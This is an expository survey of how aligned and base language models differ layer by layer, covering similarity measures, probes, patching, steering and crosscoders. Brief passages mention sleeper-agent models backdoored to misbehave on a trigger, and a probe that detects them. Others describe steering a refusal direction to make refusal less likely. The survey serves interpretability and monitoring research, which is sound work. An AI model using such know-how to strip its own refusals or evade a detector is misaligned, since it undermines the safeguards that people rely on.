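# Where aligned and base language models differ: layer-by-layer comparison, probes and the choice of intervention layer

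## Base models, aligned models and four meanings of "where they differ"

A base language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. That is all it does. A question typed into a base model may get an answer, or a second question, or the rest of some imaginary web page, whichever is the likeliest continuation. An aligned model is the same network after further training has made an assistant of it. ("Aligned" here names the training and passes no verdict on how well the model behaves. Papers also write "post-trained", "instruct" or "chat" model.)

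Since the two networks have the same layers in the same order, researchers can give both the same text and compare the numbers each computes at every layer. They want to know what the further training changed, and where. "Where" usually means "at which layer", because anyone who wants to monitor or alter a model's behaviour from the inside has to pick a layer to work at. The main question is whether the layer where the two models differ most is also the layer where a classifier best detects the behaviour of interest, and the layer where an intervention works best.

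### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Nearly all these models are transformers. A transformer splits a prompt into tokens and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token's position. The vector starts as a fixed code for the token and then passes through the layers, several dozen in a typical model. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

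A layer has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block (or MLP) then transforms what has arrived at each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the update, leaving out some rescaling steps, as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

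where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$ and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has made its addition. An activation, in the sense used from here on, is the value of $h_\ell$ at one layer and one token position. A 32-layer model reading a 50-token prompt therefore yields 1,600 activations, each of them a vector.

Attention lets each position draw on earlier positions but not later ones, and the model's next word comes from the last position, after the final layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that when a prompt shows a text and then asks a question about it, whatever the model has computed about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. A location inside a transformer therefore has two coordinates, depth and position, and a claim about "layer 16" is incomplete without the tokens it applies to.

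### How a base model becomes an aligned one

Developers call the further training post-training, and it usually has several stages. *Tülu 3* (2024), an openly published recipe that other open models have since followed, has three. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good responses to prompts. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to post-training, explains that this stage makes a model answer instead of merely continuing the text. The second is preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers marked to show which one people preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model directly on the pairs, while the older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first trains a separate model to score answers. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes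 as replacing the learned scorer with a fixed rule, such as a check that the answer to a maths problem is correct.

The order of the stages can vary. The developers of Apertus, one of the model families that Laubrock studied, put a reinforcement-learning stage before DPO, and *Olmo 3* (2025) includes a variant that goes from the base model directly to reinforcement learning. The Olmo 3 developers also published the intermediate checkpoints, so outsiders can compare the model before and after each stage. With other models, outsiders often can't even compare the base and aligned versions. *Olmo 3* notes, for example, that Qwen3 32B, a strong open model of similar size, has no released base version.

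### Why the comparison is possible, and what can spoil it

An aligned model starts from the base model's weights and inherits its coordinates. Laubrock relies on this shared origin when he joins the lower layers of one model to the upper layers of the other with no translation step. A shared architecture alone would not make the two models' activations comparable. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave a model's behaviour unchanged. Two models trained from separate random starts may therefore hold the same information along different directions, and subtracting one's activations from the other's would be meaningless. Barez and colleagues warn that even when an aligned model starts from the base model's weights, some directions can rotate during fine-tuning, so a feature that seems new may be an old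 one whose direction has changed.

There's a second complication, and it follows from the addition rule above. Write $u_k$ for everything that layer $k$ adds to the stream. The gap between the aligned model (A) and the base model (B) after layer $\ell$ is then

$$h^A_\ell - h^B_\ell = (h^A_0 - h^B_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} (u^A_k - u^B_k)$$

A term in that sum can be large because training changed the weights of layer $k$, or because an earlier layer altered the input to layer $k$, even if layer $k$'s own weights did not change. A large gap at layer 20 therefore does not by itself show that training changed layer 20.

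Both models must also receive identical text. If each generated its own reply, some of the difference between their activations would come from the different words. The researcher must also compare the same token position in both models. The prompt format is the easiest thing to get wrong. Aligned models normally receive their input inside a chat template, a frame of special tokens that marks where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end, while base models normally receive plain text. If a researcher gives each model its usual format, both the model and the format differ between the two conditions.

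*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight pairs of base and aligned models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, on prompts that invite a model to talk about itself. Another language model then judged how often the replies contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") and how often they claimed some felt experience.

| Model and prompt format | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies claiming experience |
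|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text | 12% | 5.5% |
| Aligned, plain text | 36% | 15% |
| Aligned, chat template | 53% | 1% |

Of the 41-point rise in disclaimers between the top and bottom rows, 17 points appeared when Maczan added the template to a model without changing its weights, so the whole rise can't be credited to training. Comparing across formats is more misleading in the last column, where it reverses the direction of the difference. On the same plain text, the aligned models claimed experience almost three times as often as the base models did, but the comparison across formats makes training seem to have nearly eliminated such claims.

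The activations show the same pattern. For each pair of models, Maczan averaged the middle-layer activations in each of the three conditions and drew a line from the base model's average to that of the aligned model with its template. The aligned model without the template fell, on average, 38% of the way along this line, so by this measure most of the distance came with the template. Maczan treats this only as supporting evidence, because the averages reflect every difference between the conditions, not just the disclaimers.

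Running the base model with the template too doesn't always solve the problem. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that chat-formatted prompts made the base version of Qwen3-1.7B produce gibberish. That paper instead used plain prompts for the base model and chat prompts for the aligned one, and acknowledges that the comparison mixes the effects of training and template handling. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) used the fullest design, testing all four combinations of model and format. Laubrock bases his claims about training on comparisons where both models receive the same plain prompt, and marks any comparison across formats as confounded.

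The plain prompt, however, takes the aligned model out of the format it was trained for. Laubrock cites earlier comparisons suggesting that much of what chat training adds is concentrated at the template's own tokens, which a plain prompt lacks. Comparing the two models on plain prompts alone can therefore miss a good part of the change. Running the aligned model in both formats, as Maczan did, at least shows how much the format affects the results.

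### Four things "where" can mean

When someone asks for instructions for building a bomb, the aligned model declines, while the base model continues the text, perhaps with instructions or an invented forum thread. Where in the network do the two models differ?

One could measure the difference directly by running the same request through both models and computing the distance between their activations at each layer. Plotting this distance against depth gives a divergence profile, whose peak marks the layer where the activations are furthest apart. But the distance reflects everything that alignment training changed for this prompt, including tone, layout and the habit of opening with an apology. If the gap is just as wide for a harmless request, such as one for a cake recipe, it has little to do with refusal.

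One could also look for the layer where the danger is decodable. A probe is a classifier, usually a linear one, that researchers train on a model's activations to predict some property, in this case whether a request is dangerous or harmless. The best layer for the probe need not be one where the two models differ. A base model also has to distinguish text about bombs from text about cakes to predict the next words well, so a probe may succeed in both models at a layer that alignment training hardly changed. A good probe also doesn't show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues stress that activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. And because information stays in the residual stream until some layer removes it, a probe may do about equally well over a long run of layers.

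A third approach is to swap parts between the models and observe how their behaviour changes. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another run or another model. Model stitching runs the lower layers of one model and the upper layers of the other as a single network. If the aligned model stops refusing once it receives the base model's activations at layer 12, something at layer 12 mattered for the refusal. This is causal evidence, which distances and probes don't supply, but the result can depend on the direction of the swap. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, patched activations between base and aligned models that were judging simple factual statements. Moving the base model's activations into the aligned model almost always worked, but the reverse often failed. They conclude that the aligned model can still use the base model's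 representations of facts and has also developed new ones.

Finally, there is the layer where an intervention gives the best result. Steering means adding a vector to the activations during a run in order to change behaviour. For refusal, the usual vector is a difference of averages,

$$r_\ell = \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{refused requests}) - \text{mean}(h_\ell \mid \text{accepted requests})$$

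and the researcher adds it to make refusal more likely or removes it to make refusal less likely. As Barez and colleagues recount, the study that introduced this refusal direction, by Arditi and colleagues in 2024, found its vector by searching over layers and token positions for the one that performed best. The search is what entitles anyone to speak of a best layer. Maczan, by contrast, steered disclaimers at the middle layer of each model and tried no other, so his success shows that the middle layer works and leaves open whether another would work better. "Best" also depends on what one is prepared to put up with. At the strength Maczan settled on, steering raised the disclaimer rate from 54% to 77% and broke fewer than 1% of the replies; at the next strength he reports, 15% of the replies were broken and the disclaimer rate was down to 65%.

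Du and colleagues also compared the two models' refusal directions and found that they differ. The aligned model's direction works when transferred to the base model, but the base model's has little effect in the aligned one. Their truthfulness directions are close to each other and transfer well. So even for a single pair of models, where they differ depends on the behaviour being studied, and researchers who choose a layer for one behaviour need to test it again for another.

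Barez and colleagues draw much the same distinctions. They separate what differs between two models, where a behaviour is causally located, and whether intervening there changes the behaviour. They treat probing as separate from all three.

### What depends on the answer

Decodability may be enough for monitoring. Barez and colleagues describe work on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear detector on the residual stream identified the triggered cases with an AUC above 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its designers could choose the layer by accuracy alone because the detector only had to flag the misbehaviour, not explain it.

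Steering leaves less room for error. Barez and colleagues note that even when researchers have located a mechanism and confirmed it with causal tests, it does not automatically give reliable control over the behaviour. Choosing a steering layer from a divergence profile or a probe curve relies on a proxy for the direct test, which is to steer at that layer and measure the behaviour. Similarly, if a few layers carried most of the effect of alignment training, a developer could save compute by retraining those and freezing the rest, but only if the method for choosing them picks layers where retraining helps.

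Other claims are more general, holding that alignment is "shallow" or sits in one part of the network. The best known is the superficial alignment hypothesis, which says that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and that post-training mostly teaches it a format and a style. "Shallow" here describes what post-training teaches, though it is easily misread as meaning that only the last few layers changed. Laubrock finds his results largely consistent with the hypothesis as far as the representation of the text goes, but the change he traced was not confined to the final stages of processing.

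*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) finds that the mechanism behind siding with a user's stated opinion is already present in the base model, which suggests that post-training strengthens this tendency rather than creating it. After post-training, the average effect of the ten strongest early attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention block) more than doubled, from 0.051 to 0.116, while the parts that retrieve the answer hardly changed. The size of the increase is less certain, because the comparison matched the wording of the prompts but kept the chat template for the aligned model, which may account for some of the increase.

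## Measuring how far the two models' activations differ at each layer

To draw a divergence profile, a researcher stores both models' activations at every layer, reduces each text to one vector per layer, and measures how much the two models' vectors differ. Both the measure and the method of reducing texts to vectors can change the shape of the curve, sometimes completely.

Storing every activation takes too much space, so the data has to be reduced. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, give the example of a model with 40 layers and 4,096 dimensions reading texts of 256 tokens. One text yields about 42 million numbers per model, and a thousand texts yield 42 billion. A common solution is mean pooling, which averages the activations over all the tokens of a text. Another is to keep only the activations at a single position, such as the last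 token of the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses an approach between these two, computing one similarity curve for the questions and another for the answers.

### Five measures, tried on three points

Fix a layer, and write $b_i$ for the base model's vector on input $i$, $a_i$ for the aligned model's vector on the same input, and $n$ for the number of inputs. Three of the measures compare the vectors directly:

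$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i \cdot b_i}{\|a_i\|\,\|b_i\|}$$

$$\text{mean shift} = \|\bar{a} - \bar{b}\|$$

$$\text{relative distance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\|a_i - b_i\|}{\|b_i\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The mean shift is the distance between the two models' average activations, $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$. The relative distance divides each distance between the two models' activations by the length of the base model's vector, so a distance of 3 gives a larger value at a layer where activations are short.

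Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how the two models arrange the inputs. For each model, one subtracts the average activation (the "centring") and then fills an $n \times n$ table with the dot products between every pair of inputs. The table records which inputs lie close together in that model. CKA is the cosine similarity of the two tables, each read as one long vector. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way of comparing networks and gave an equivalent formula that avoids building the tables:

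$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\|A^\top B\|_F^2}{\|A^\top A\|_F\,\|B^\top B\|_F}$$

Here the rows of $A$ and $B$ are the centred activations of the aligned and base models, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Procrustes distance also starts from centred activations. It turns one set until it fits the other as closely as possible, and measures what remains:

$$d = \min_{Q}\, \|B - AQ\|_F$$

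where $Q$ ranges over rotations and reflections. The minimum has a known general solution, for which the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) cites a 1966 paper by Schönemann.

A toy example shows how much these measures can disagree. Suppose a base model has two-dimensional activations and maps three inputs to (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The table shows four ways the aligned model's activations could differ from these.

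| Change to the base activations | Mean shift | Mean cosine | Relative distance | CKA | Procrustes distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add (3, 0) to each | 3 | 0.33 | 2.71 | 1 | 0 |
| Rotate all by a quarter turn | 0 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Double the length of each | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Triple the second coordinate | 0 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.85 | 2.74 |

In the first row, the aligned activations are (4, 0), (3, 1) and (2, −1). The cosines for the three inputs are 1, 0.32 and −0.32, which average 0.33, and the mean shift is 3. The models look far apart on those two measures, but CKA is exactly 1 because centring removes the added (3, 0) and leaves the original three points. This matters for alignment because a steering vector is also a single vector added to every activation. A layer with a CKA of 1 could therefore, in principle, still be where the aligned model acquires its tendency to refuse.

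The quarter turn brings the mean cosine down to 0 and again leaves CKA at 1. Kornblith and colleagues wanted a measure that rotation doesn't change because they were comparing networks trained from different random starts, whose coordinates have no common meaning. They also showed why a measure shouldn't ignore every invertible linear transformation, as some older ones do. When a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, such a measure generally gives the same score whatever the activations are. But a base model and the aligned model trained from it do share coordinates, and the later layers read information along fixed directions, so a rotation is a real change and there is less reason to ignore it.

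As the last two rows show, cosine similarity does not detect a change of length, and the mean shift stays at 0 under any change that leaves the average where it was. Relative distance responds to all four changes but does not show which one occurred. Plotting several measures is therefore useful, and a disagreement between two curves is often informative. For instance, if the mean shift is large while CKA stays near 1, the activations for most inputs have moved together.

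### The profile of supervised fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues plotted several layer-by-layer comparisons. To isolate supervised fine-tuning, they chose model families with a published checkpoint from after that stage and before any preference training. These were OLMo 2, in four sizes from 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Mistral-7B. For the pooled measures, they took samples of 1,000 texts from test sets that included school mathematics, Wikipedia articles, programming problems and toxic language.

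In the largest model (32B), CKA between the base and fine-tuned versions stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the final layer. The mean shift stayed below 1 for the first 35 of 40 layers and climbed above 12 in the last five, and cosine similarity showed the same late change. The mean-shift figures may come from a smaller model, since the 32B model has more than 56 layers. Across the models, similarity declined slowly and then dropped near the end.

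A CKA of 0.94 is still high, and Zhao and colleagues found that the activations of the base and fine-tuned models have very similar geometry. They computed the effective rank, which estimates how many directions the activations use, and the spectral norm, which measures their extent along the largest direction. Both measures followed nearly the same course through the two models. In the last fifth of the layers, the effective rank collapsed and the spectral norm rose above 500 in both models. The two models therefore diverge in layers where each model's activations are already changing drastically, so the late rise in their difference could have causes other than alignment. When Zhao and colleagues retrained selected layers, they got their best results from the middle of the network, where the difference between the models changes little from layer to layer.

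The late drop may not hold for every kind of training. *PRISM* (2026) used CKA to measure the effects of mid-training (a further round of training on selected data before post-training) and of the reinforcement learning that followed. Using 200 mean-pooled prompts of each type, it found that reinforcement learning left CKA above 0.998 at every layer. The effect of mid-training depended on both the model and the text. Granite-3.3 changed most at its output layer on maths problems, Llama-3.1 changed most on ordinary web text, and in Nemotron-H the change was spread over the later middle layers. A layer profile measured on one model with one kind of prompt may therefore not hold for other models or prompts.

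*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (Li, Sen and colleagues, 2026) measures change in attention patterns, the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones, rather than in the residual stream. The researchers took four models of up to 7 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for sentiment classification, question answering or translation. For every layer, they computed the average KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) between the patterns before and after fine-tuning. They then used a fast approximation to activation patching to estimate which components the fine-tuned model relied on. The important components clustered in a few layers, and their distribution was largely uncorrelated with the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. These narrow tasks are not alignment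 training, but the result suggests that how much a layer changes may be a poor guide to its importance.

### Too few inputs for too many dimensions

CKA has a statistical fault that can inflate scores like 0.98 and 0.94. In a space with thousands of dimensions, random vectors are nearly perpendicular, so their dot products with each other are small compared with their dot products with themselves, which fill the diagonal of the table. Two tables built from unrelated data will therefore look alike, because both have large values on the diagonal and small values elsewhere.

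Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, quote an approximation for the score that two sets of unrelated random data will receive. When both have $P$ dimensions and there are $N$ inputs, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{unrelated}} \approx \frac{P}{P + N + 1}$$

With 4,096 dimensions, two sets of unrelated noise have a CKA score of about 0.95 on 200 inputs, 0.80 on 1,000 and 0.29 on 10,000. Small samples are not unusual. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that REEF, which uses CKA to judge whether one language model derives from another, compares models on 200 samples.

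Zhao and colleagues used the uncorrected CKA formula with 1,000 inputs. If unrelated activations would score 0.80, a fall from 1 to 0.94 covers about 30% of the available range, so the late change is larger than it looks. The true floor is probably lower than 0.80, because real activations use far fewer directions than random noise does. The effective rank also falls sharply near the output, so the upward bias should be weaker there than in the middle layers, and some of the late drop in CKA could come from this weaker bias. Zhao and colleagues did not test this, but it can't explain the whole pattern, because the mean shift and the cosine also change late and do not have this bias.

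Debiased CKA is a well-established correction that removes the contribution of the diagonal. Its values can run from −1 to 1, with unrelated data near 0 (*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, 2026). The correction is harmless when it isn't needed. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) used it with 25,000 inputs and at most 2,048 dimensions, and the score was at most 0.00054 when the inputs of one network were shuffled so that the pairs no longer matched.

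Murphy and colleagues recommend this shuffling as a routine control. They compared image-recognition networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures. Ordinary CKA rose through the layers, which seemed to show that later layers resembled the brain more closely. With one type of recording, CKA rose just as much after they shuffled the brain data. Shuffling can also be used to correct measures that have no debiased version. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) uses scores from shuffled data to calibrate the real score, and for CKA the result closely matches the debiased value.

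Using more inputs also helps. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), which compares vision models, linear CKA was stable at about 10,000 images. Activations for that many inputs may not fit in memory, but *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) shows how to compute CKA by averaging over small batches.

### When a few points set the score

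Debiasing does not cure CKA's sensitivity to outliers. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered two identical sets of activations and moved a single point in one of them further and further away. They proved that CKA between the two sets then approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\text{mean}\,\|x\|^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

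where $\hat{x}$ is the original position of the moved point and $D$ is the effective number of dimensions. With 1,000 inputs, a point of average length and an effective dimension of 25, the limit is about 0.005. The other 999 activations are identical in the two sets, and CKA nevertheless reports almost no similarity. The point has to move a long way for this to happen, though.

A much smaller shift is enough to lower CKA when a whole group of points moves together. Davari and colleagues took the activations of an image classifier and moved one class of images away from the rest, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA fell quickly towards 0, although one linear classifier could still sort both the original and the moved activations with over 90% accuracy. In a language model, alignment training might similarly push the activations for dangerous requests further from those for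 harmless ones. CKA could then fall sharply at the affected layer, while a probe that separated the two kinds of request in the base model still worked in the aligned one.

A high score can also be misleading. Davari and colleagues compared a network trained on correctly labelled images with one trained on random labels and another with no training. CKA was high in the early layers, even though the three networks' filters there were drastically different. They also showed that the score can be manipulated on purpose, by retraining a network with 85.9% accuracy so that the chart of CKA between its layers looked like a Christmas tree, a goblin or a carrot, while accuracy stayed above 85%. Alignment training doesn't aim to produce particular CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit CKA. They recommend using it alongside other measures, especially easily interpreted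 ones such as Procrustes distance.

### What pooling hides

All the measures so far depend on what the researcher counts as one input, such as a single token or the average over a whole prompt. If the two models' activations on a 100-token prompt differ at only five tokens, by 10 units in the same direction, the average difference over the prompt is 0.5. If the differences point in opposite directions, they can cancel completely.

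Training changes activations more at some tokens than at others. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) fed the middle-layer activations of the base version of Gemma 2 2B into the upper layers of its chat version, and measured how far the predictions moved from those of the intact chat model. The gap was more than three times as large over nine tokens at the start of a response as over the whole response. Much of it closed when they used the chat model's activations at the template tokens and the base model's everywhere else. A profile pooled over a long response would therefore understate the difference at the tokens where the two models differ most.

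An alternative is to treat each token as a separate input. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) does this to study how a system prompt, the developer's opening instructions, changes the processing of a user's query. It computes CKA over the tokens of each query and averages the scores over 100 queries. It also uses Procrustes analysis and cosine similarity. Each CKA score is based on a small sample, because a query may have only 50 tokens. With 4,096 dimensions, the approximation above then gives a CKA of 0.99 for unrelated noise. The paper prints the uncorrected formula, so a high score is weak evidence that little has changed. Researchers studying how models judge AI authorship have instead compared the two models separately for each part of the prompt.

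### Comparing one behaviour at a time

Divergence profiles reflect everything that training changed. *Comparing representation vectors between llama 2 base and chat*, a post by Nina Panickssery (then publishing as Nina Rimsky), is an early attempt to narrow the comparison to one behaviour. She used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as sycophancy, power-seeking and survival instinct. For each question, she ran the model once with the answer that displayed the behaviour and once with the answer that didn't, and took the difference between the activations at the position of the answer. Averaging these differences gave a "behaviour vector" for each layer. She built the vectors separately for Llama 2 7B and its chat version, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two models' vectors.

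The subtraction removes whatever the two answers share. In the toy example above, adding (3, 0) to every activation leaves the difference between the first two points at (1, −1), so a uniform shift would not change a behaviour vector. The method therefore tests whether the two models distinguish the answers along the same direction.

Similarity started near 1 in the first layers and fell partway towards its minimum. For some behaviours it then recovered to about 0.9 around layer 11 before falling again, a pattern that Panickssery called "double descent". Around the same layer, the vectors within each model began to change more smoothly from one layer to the next. She hypothesised that by then the model has extracted the high-level information it needs to describe the concept, so the representation stays more consistent in later layers. The post covers one pair of models, and she described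 it as a rough write-up of a single day's experiment. Still, it was an early sign that a behaviour can have a profile quite unlike the smooth late drop that Zhao and colleagues found for activations as a whole.

### Crosscoders

A researcher who doesn't know in advance which behaviours have changed can use a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. A crosscoder is a small network trained on pairs of activations, one from each model, at a single layer. It learns a large dictionary of features and describes each pair of activations as a sum of a few of them:

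$$h^B(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d^B_j + c^B, \qquad h^A(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\, d^A_j + c^A$$

The strength $f_j(x)$ of feature $j$ on text $x$ is the same for both models, but each model has its own direction for the feature ($d^B_j$ for the base model, $d^A_j$ for the aligned model) and its own constant ($c^B$ or $c^A$). If the length of $d^B_j$ is near zero and the length of $d^A_j$ is not, the feature contributes only to the aligned model, and researchers call it "chat-only". They can then read the texts on which the feature is strongest to work out what it represents.

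Lindsey's version keeps the description short with an L1 penalty, a term in the training loss proportional to each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. Minder and colleagues found that this penalty can make features falsely appear chat-only. Suppose, to simplify, that a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and that training minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus the total length of the two directions. The best length is then 0.5 for the chat model's direction and zero for the base model's, because any positive length there adds more to the penalty than it removes from the error. The crosscoder thus labels the concept chat-only, although the base model has it at 40% of the chat model's strength. Minder and colleagues call this complete shrinkage. They also describe a second fault, latent decoupling, in which the base model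 contains the concept but the crosscoder reconstructs it there from a combination of other features.

To find features wrongly classed as chat-only, they calculated how well each one could explain the base model's activations. They applied this test to a crosscoder trained at layer 13, the middle layer, of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, and found that most of its 3,176 chat-only features were artefacts. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, a different rule that keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs and doesn't penalise length. Nearly all of its chat-only features passed the test. These included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings and several different grounds for refusal, and 40% of them were active mainly on template tokens.

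The corrected dictionary still misses part of the difference between the two models. Minder and colleagues added everything the crosscoder had learned about the chat model to the base model's activations, then ran the result through the chat model's upper layers. This reduced the gap in predictions by 78% over the nine early tokens but by only 59% over full responses. The rest of the difference lay in what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct.

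Crosscoders can also miss real differences. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain that the training objective favors features that help to reconstruct both models, so the crosscoder learns shared features first and features exclusive to one model late. To counter this, they reserve part of the dictionary for each model. On artificial data, where they knew which concepts were exclusive, this version recovered more of them than the standard one did, but it usually also mislabelled more features as exclusive. They accept this trade-off for safety audits because they consider a missed difference worse than a false alarm.

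These crosscoders don't help a researcher find a layer, because the researcher has to choose one before training them. Minder and colleagues used the middle layer because they expected it to have the richest representations, and Jiralerspong and Bricken also used middle layers. The resulting features describe how the models differ at that depth. To learn whether a refusal feature is stronger at layer 5 or layer 20, a researcher would have to train more crosscoders at those layers and match their features.

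## Why the last layers nearly always change most

Zhao and colleagues' profiles stay nearly flat through most of the network and change sharply in the last few layers. Almost every kind of fine-tuning produces a profile like this, including kinds that teach the model no new behaviour, and a change at the first layer alone can cause a wide gap at the last. The profiles therefore don't show that fine-tuning acted mainly on the last layers.

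### Where the gap at a layer comes from

Write $\Delta_\ell = h^A_\ell - h^B_\ell$ for the gap between the aligned and base models after layer $\ell$, and $f^A_\ell$ and $f^B_\ell$ for what each model's layer computes from the residual stream and adds to it. Then

$$\Delta_\ell = \underbrace{\Delta_{\ell-1}}_{\text{inherited}} + \underbrace{f^A_\ell(h^A_{\ell-1}) - f^B_\ell(h^A_{\ell-1})}_{\text{changed weights}} + \underbrace{f^B_\ell(h^A_{\ell-1}) - f^B_\ell(h^B_{\ell-1})}_{\text{reaction}}$$

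A divergence profile plots only the sum of three parts. The inherited part is the gap that already existed below layer $\ell$. The second part compares the two models' versions of the layer on the same input, so it is zero unless training changed the layer's weights. The third part compares the base model's version of the layer on two different inputs, which measures how an unchanged layer reacts when something below it has changed.

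The total can be very misleading. Suppose a model has four layers and its stream holds a single number, which starts at 1. Each layer adds $0.5h$, where $h$ is the current value. Training changes only the first layer, which now adds $0.6h$.

| Layer | Base | Trained | Gap | Inherited | Changed weights | Reaction | Gap relative to base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 6.7% |
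| 2 | 2.25 | 2.4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | 6.7% |
| 3 | 3.375 | 3.6 | 0.225 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.075 | 6.7% |
| 4 | 5.0625 | 5.4 | 0.3375 | 0.225 | 0 | 0.1125 | 6.7% |

The gap is widest at layer 4, although training changed only layer 1. Layer 4 also adds the most to the gap (0.1125, against 0.10 at layer 1), so measuring each layer's contribution doesn't identify the changed layer either. The relative gap does, because it jumps to 6.7% at layer 1 and then stays there.

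Real residual streams grow too. The post *residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* reports this for a range of language models, with an average growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. Over that model's 48 layers, the stream's norm grows about eightfold, so a gap between models that stayed a fixed fraction of the norm would also grow eightfold. This growth can inflate Zhao and colleagues' mean shift in later layers. It doesn't affect their CKA and cosine curves, because both measures ignore uniform growth, so the late drop in those curves needs another explanation.

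Dividing by the length of the stream only partly corrects the problem, because unchanged layers can amplify some directions more than others. If each layer adds 50% to the stream's size along the direction that training altered, but only 10% to the rest of the stream, the relative gap still grows by a factor of 1.36 per layer, as long as the altered direction remains a small part of the stream.

Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, isolate the part of the change that comes from changed weights. They run the aligned model and, at each layer, also apply the base model's weights to the same input. The difference between the two outputs is the "fine-tuning component". Enlarging this component by 25% in every layer of Llama 2 13B raised the model's agreement with statements of Christian belief by 24%.

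They also prove an upper limit on the distance between the two models' final activations. The limit contains the factor $(1+K)^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers and $K$ is the most that a base layer's output can change per unit of change in its input. In the example above, $K$ is 0.5, and the gap grew by a factor of 1.5 per layer. With 32 such layers the factor would exceed 400,000, so the limit is far too loose to predict the gap in a real model. It does show that a small early change can, in principle, become a large late one even if the later layers are not trained.

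The final gap and the fine-tuning component can move in opposite directions. Nuti and colleagues prompted Llama 2 7B with a growing number of example refusals followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples increased, the relative difference between the base and aligned models' final activations at first shrank, while the share of the computation that came from changed weights grew. Their measure sums all layers' contributions into one number per prompt, so it can't identify which layers were responsible. The same calculation without the sum would show each layer's contribution.

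### The finding in BERT and the suspicion about gradients

Fine-tuning mostly changed the later layers even in BERT, an early 12-layer transformer that predates chat models. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared the model before and after training on three tasks. The comparison, related to CKA, measured the similarities between 5,000 tokens in each version and correlated the two sets. After training on inference between sentences, the activations had changed mainly in the top layers, and the second-to-last layer still had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. Training on reading comprehension changed the model little up to layer 7. Training on grammatical parsing was the exception, changing the model from layer 4 or 5 onwards.

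They then froze the lower layers and trained only the rest. Accuracy on inference held up until the freeze reached the last two layers, and reading comprehension suffered once three or fewer layers could change. This fits the profiles, but it shows only that changing the top layers is enough to learn these tasks, not that ordinary training, which can change every layer, learns them there. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (2021) also reports conflicting evidence. The later layers of a fine-tuned model were the ones that differed starkly from the original, yet removing the top few reduced performance only slightly.

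Merchant and colleagues suggested that the late peak may be a side effect of training. Training measures the error at the output and passes a correction signal, the gradient, back through the network one layer at a time. The signal can shrink on the way, so layers near the output would receive larger updates because of their position. The profile would then reflect how training works more than where the model stores the task.

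### Equalising the updates

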